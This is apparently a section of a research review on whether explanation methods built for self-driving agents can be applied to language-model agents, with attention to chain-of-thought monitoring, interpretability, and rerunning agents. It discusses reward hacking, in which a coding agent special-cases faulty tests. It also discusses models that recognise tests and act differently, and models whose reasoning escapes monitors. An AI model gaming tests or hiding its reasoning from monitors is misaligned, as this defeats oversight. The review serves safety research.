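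Their findings support the idea that tools for monitoring cars and other AI systems belong to the same field. But undesirable behaviour was the least common of the eight risks, a category that includes work on whether an agent accepts correction and what happens if it can change its own code. The review covers mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023, so it largely predates research on language models that recognise tests. It is weak evidence that methods for monitoring cooperative systems will also work on systems that behave differently when observed.

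### Written reasoning as a record of the decision

XAVI explains a decision using the record of the search that produced it. The closest equivalent for a language model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In the coding example, a sentence such as "I'll return the value this test expects" would settle a question that remained open after a thousand ordinary runs.

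In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave, but warn that this opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. Access to this reasoning is a substantial advantage over the driving case, where a self-driving car can only watch how other drivers behave.

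But a chain of thought differs from a search record. IGP2 can't choose a macro action without computing its score. A language model also computes inside its network, and it may reach a decision there without writing down the reason. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. For example, even if the reasoning is honest and complete, a weak monitor may miss a problem.

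The evidence became less encouraging during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning looked like. That was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep a plan out of it. But Cheng later pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning, which nobody had noticed because the benchmark for it did not exist when the model came out.

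In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and to control their reasoning on request, either of which could make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. Models did better without written reasoning when their underlying network was better at predicting text, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning.

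OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It rightly calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that could leave out its reasons may still write them down. The first finding is more worrying, because predicting text better is one of the main aims of building larger models. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

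Lindsey reports the same trend in released models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a model's reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor when the reward fails to capture what the developers want. So rewarding a coding agent for passing incomplete tests could both teach it to aim at passing the tests and make that aim harder to see in its reasoning.

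The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. For example, if a model adds a special case in half of its runs, its reasoning is fully informative when it reveals which runs contain the special case and uninformative when it reads the same every time. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not practise evading one. It helped all three models the researchers tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways.

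This is the most promising result for the fifth premise, but a model's reasoning can show what it is about to do without showing why. For example, a coding agent might write "I'll handle this date separately", which lets a reader predict the special case but doesn't explain its purpose.

### Looking inside the network

If the written reasoning is incomplete, researchers can try to explain the network's behaviour through its internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In principle, this could explain a language model's output as reading the tree explains GRIT's.

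The leading companies have become less ambitious about understanding their networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to research that should help with safety within about 18 months.

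One of the team's aims is to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and use such monitors, because written reasoning may reveal less and less of a model's thinking. These monitors would make the fifth premise partly true. They draw on the process that made the decision, but their readings of it may be wrong, and nobody can check them for every input the way Brewitt and colleagues checked GRIT's trees.

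Albrecht has also proposed this approach for groups of language models. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) sets out a three-part research agenda. Researchers would evaluate ethical behaviour in single agents, in their interactions and in the whole system. They would then look for the internal mechanisms behind behaviour that emerges in the group, and make small, targeted changes to the networks to correct it.

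Lee and colleagues object that methods such as debate between models and reward modelling improve behaviour without explaining its causes, so they may fail in new conditions. The same objection applies to inferring goals from behaviour. However, they suggest combining mechanistic work with explanations of "higher-level intentions and decisions", citing Gyevnar's research, and think such explanations would help non-specialists. In this plan, Edinburgh-style explanations would make the findings understandable, and evidence from inside the network would be needed to show that they are true.

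It is a position paper with no experiments, and it acknowledges that analysing large groups of models would take a lot of computation. Researchers have begun with narrower problems. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), which cites the position paper, is a case study of one kind of error, in which web agents hallucinate page elements.

### The best case for carrying the method over

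The fifth premise allows a good simulator in place of the decision process, which is easier to provide for language-model agents than for traffic. IGP2 has to simulate human drivers with a model that is often wrong about them, whereas a developer who wants to know what a coding agent would have done can run the same agent again.

Gyevnár and colleagues describe AXIS as a method for explaining any trained group of agents that has a suitable simulator. They expect most current environments for training several agents by reinforcement learning to be suitable. They also suggest that a program could learn the named actions from data.

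A coding agent in a sealed workspace meets these requirements well. It might have four tools, for reading files, editing files, running tests and submitting its work. Its task is known and its possible goals are fairly few. If it adds a special case for a faulty test, a developer could investigate in four steps:

1. Restore the workspace and the agent's record to the moment before the edit.
2. Make a copy in which the only difference is that the test is correct.
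3. Run the agent 100 times from each version.
4. Count how often it adds a special case in each.

Suppose that the agent writes the special case in 30 runs with the faulty test and in 5 with the correct one. The difference is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the faulty test made the special case more likely. Further copies could include a statement that nobody will run the tests, or that a customer will use the program on other dates. Each would help to distinguish between the agent's possible goals.

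Repeating the run a hundred times matters because language models' answers usually vary. AXIS runs each simulation only once, and at these rates a single pair of runs would show the effect less than a third of the time. Repeated runs also measure how strong a cause is, a measure that CEMA includes but AXIS does not.

Reruns require complete records, which many projects don't publish. In *Rollout Cards* (2026), listed on the same publications page, Masters, Liu and Albrecht examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been left out alongside its main scores. When they regraded saved outputs under different reporting rules, some scores changed by as much as 20.9 percentage points. They propose that researchers publish the full record of each run and the rules used to produce its score. Such records would also help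 with explanations, because researchers can restart an agent only from a moment that was saved.

Like CEMA's explanations, the results of such reruns would be consistent with the agent's behaviour without proving what produced the original edit. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a developer who learns that faulty tests lead to special cases knows to fix the tests.

### The case against

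No one has yet shown that the method works outside driving. Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS only on driving and left other domains to future work. They are also unsure how well it would work with many more agents, as in a warehouse full of robots. The coding procedure above is a plausible but untested extension.

Many agents also work in settings that developers can't rerun. An agent that negotiates by email changes what the other person knows, and nobody can restore that person to an earlier state. A second language model could play the other person, but the explanation would then depend on how well that model imitates people, the same weakness CEMA has with drivers.

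Reruns can also miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, 100 reruns will miss it 99% of the time, yet it will happen about 100 times over a million tasks. GRIT's proofs can cover rare cases because they cover all inputs, but no comparable proof exists for a large language model. Reruns are better suited to explaining a harmful action after it happens, when developers can start from the saved record, than to ruling it out beforehand.

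The most serious difficulty is that the altered workspace may look artificial, and an agent that recognises the rerun as a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Adding more runs would not fix this, because it would only measure the agent's behaviour in the test more precisely. Developers can reduce the risk by starting from real records and changing as little as possible. They can also look for signs of test recognition in the model's reasoning or inside the network, but either check may fail, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and a monitor may misread the network's internal activity.

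These difficulties tend to occur together. An agent that can carry out long, open-ended projects has more possible goals, works in environments that are harder to rerun, and is probably better at noticing when it is being tested. Its greater competence supports only one of the five premises, that it acts nearly optimally for its goal. The Edinburgh methods are therefore most useful for narrower agents, whose mistakes are usually less dangerous.
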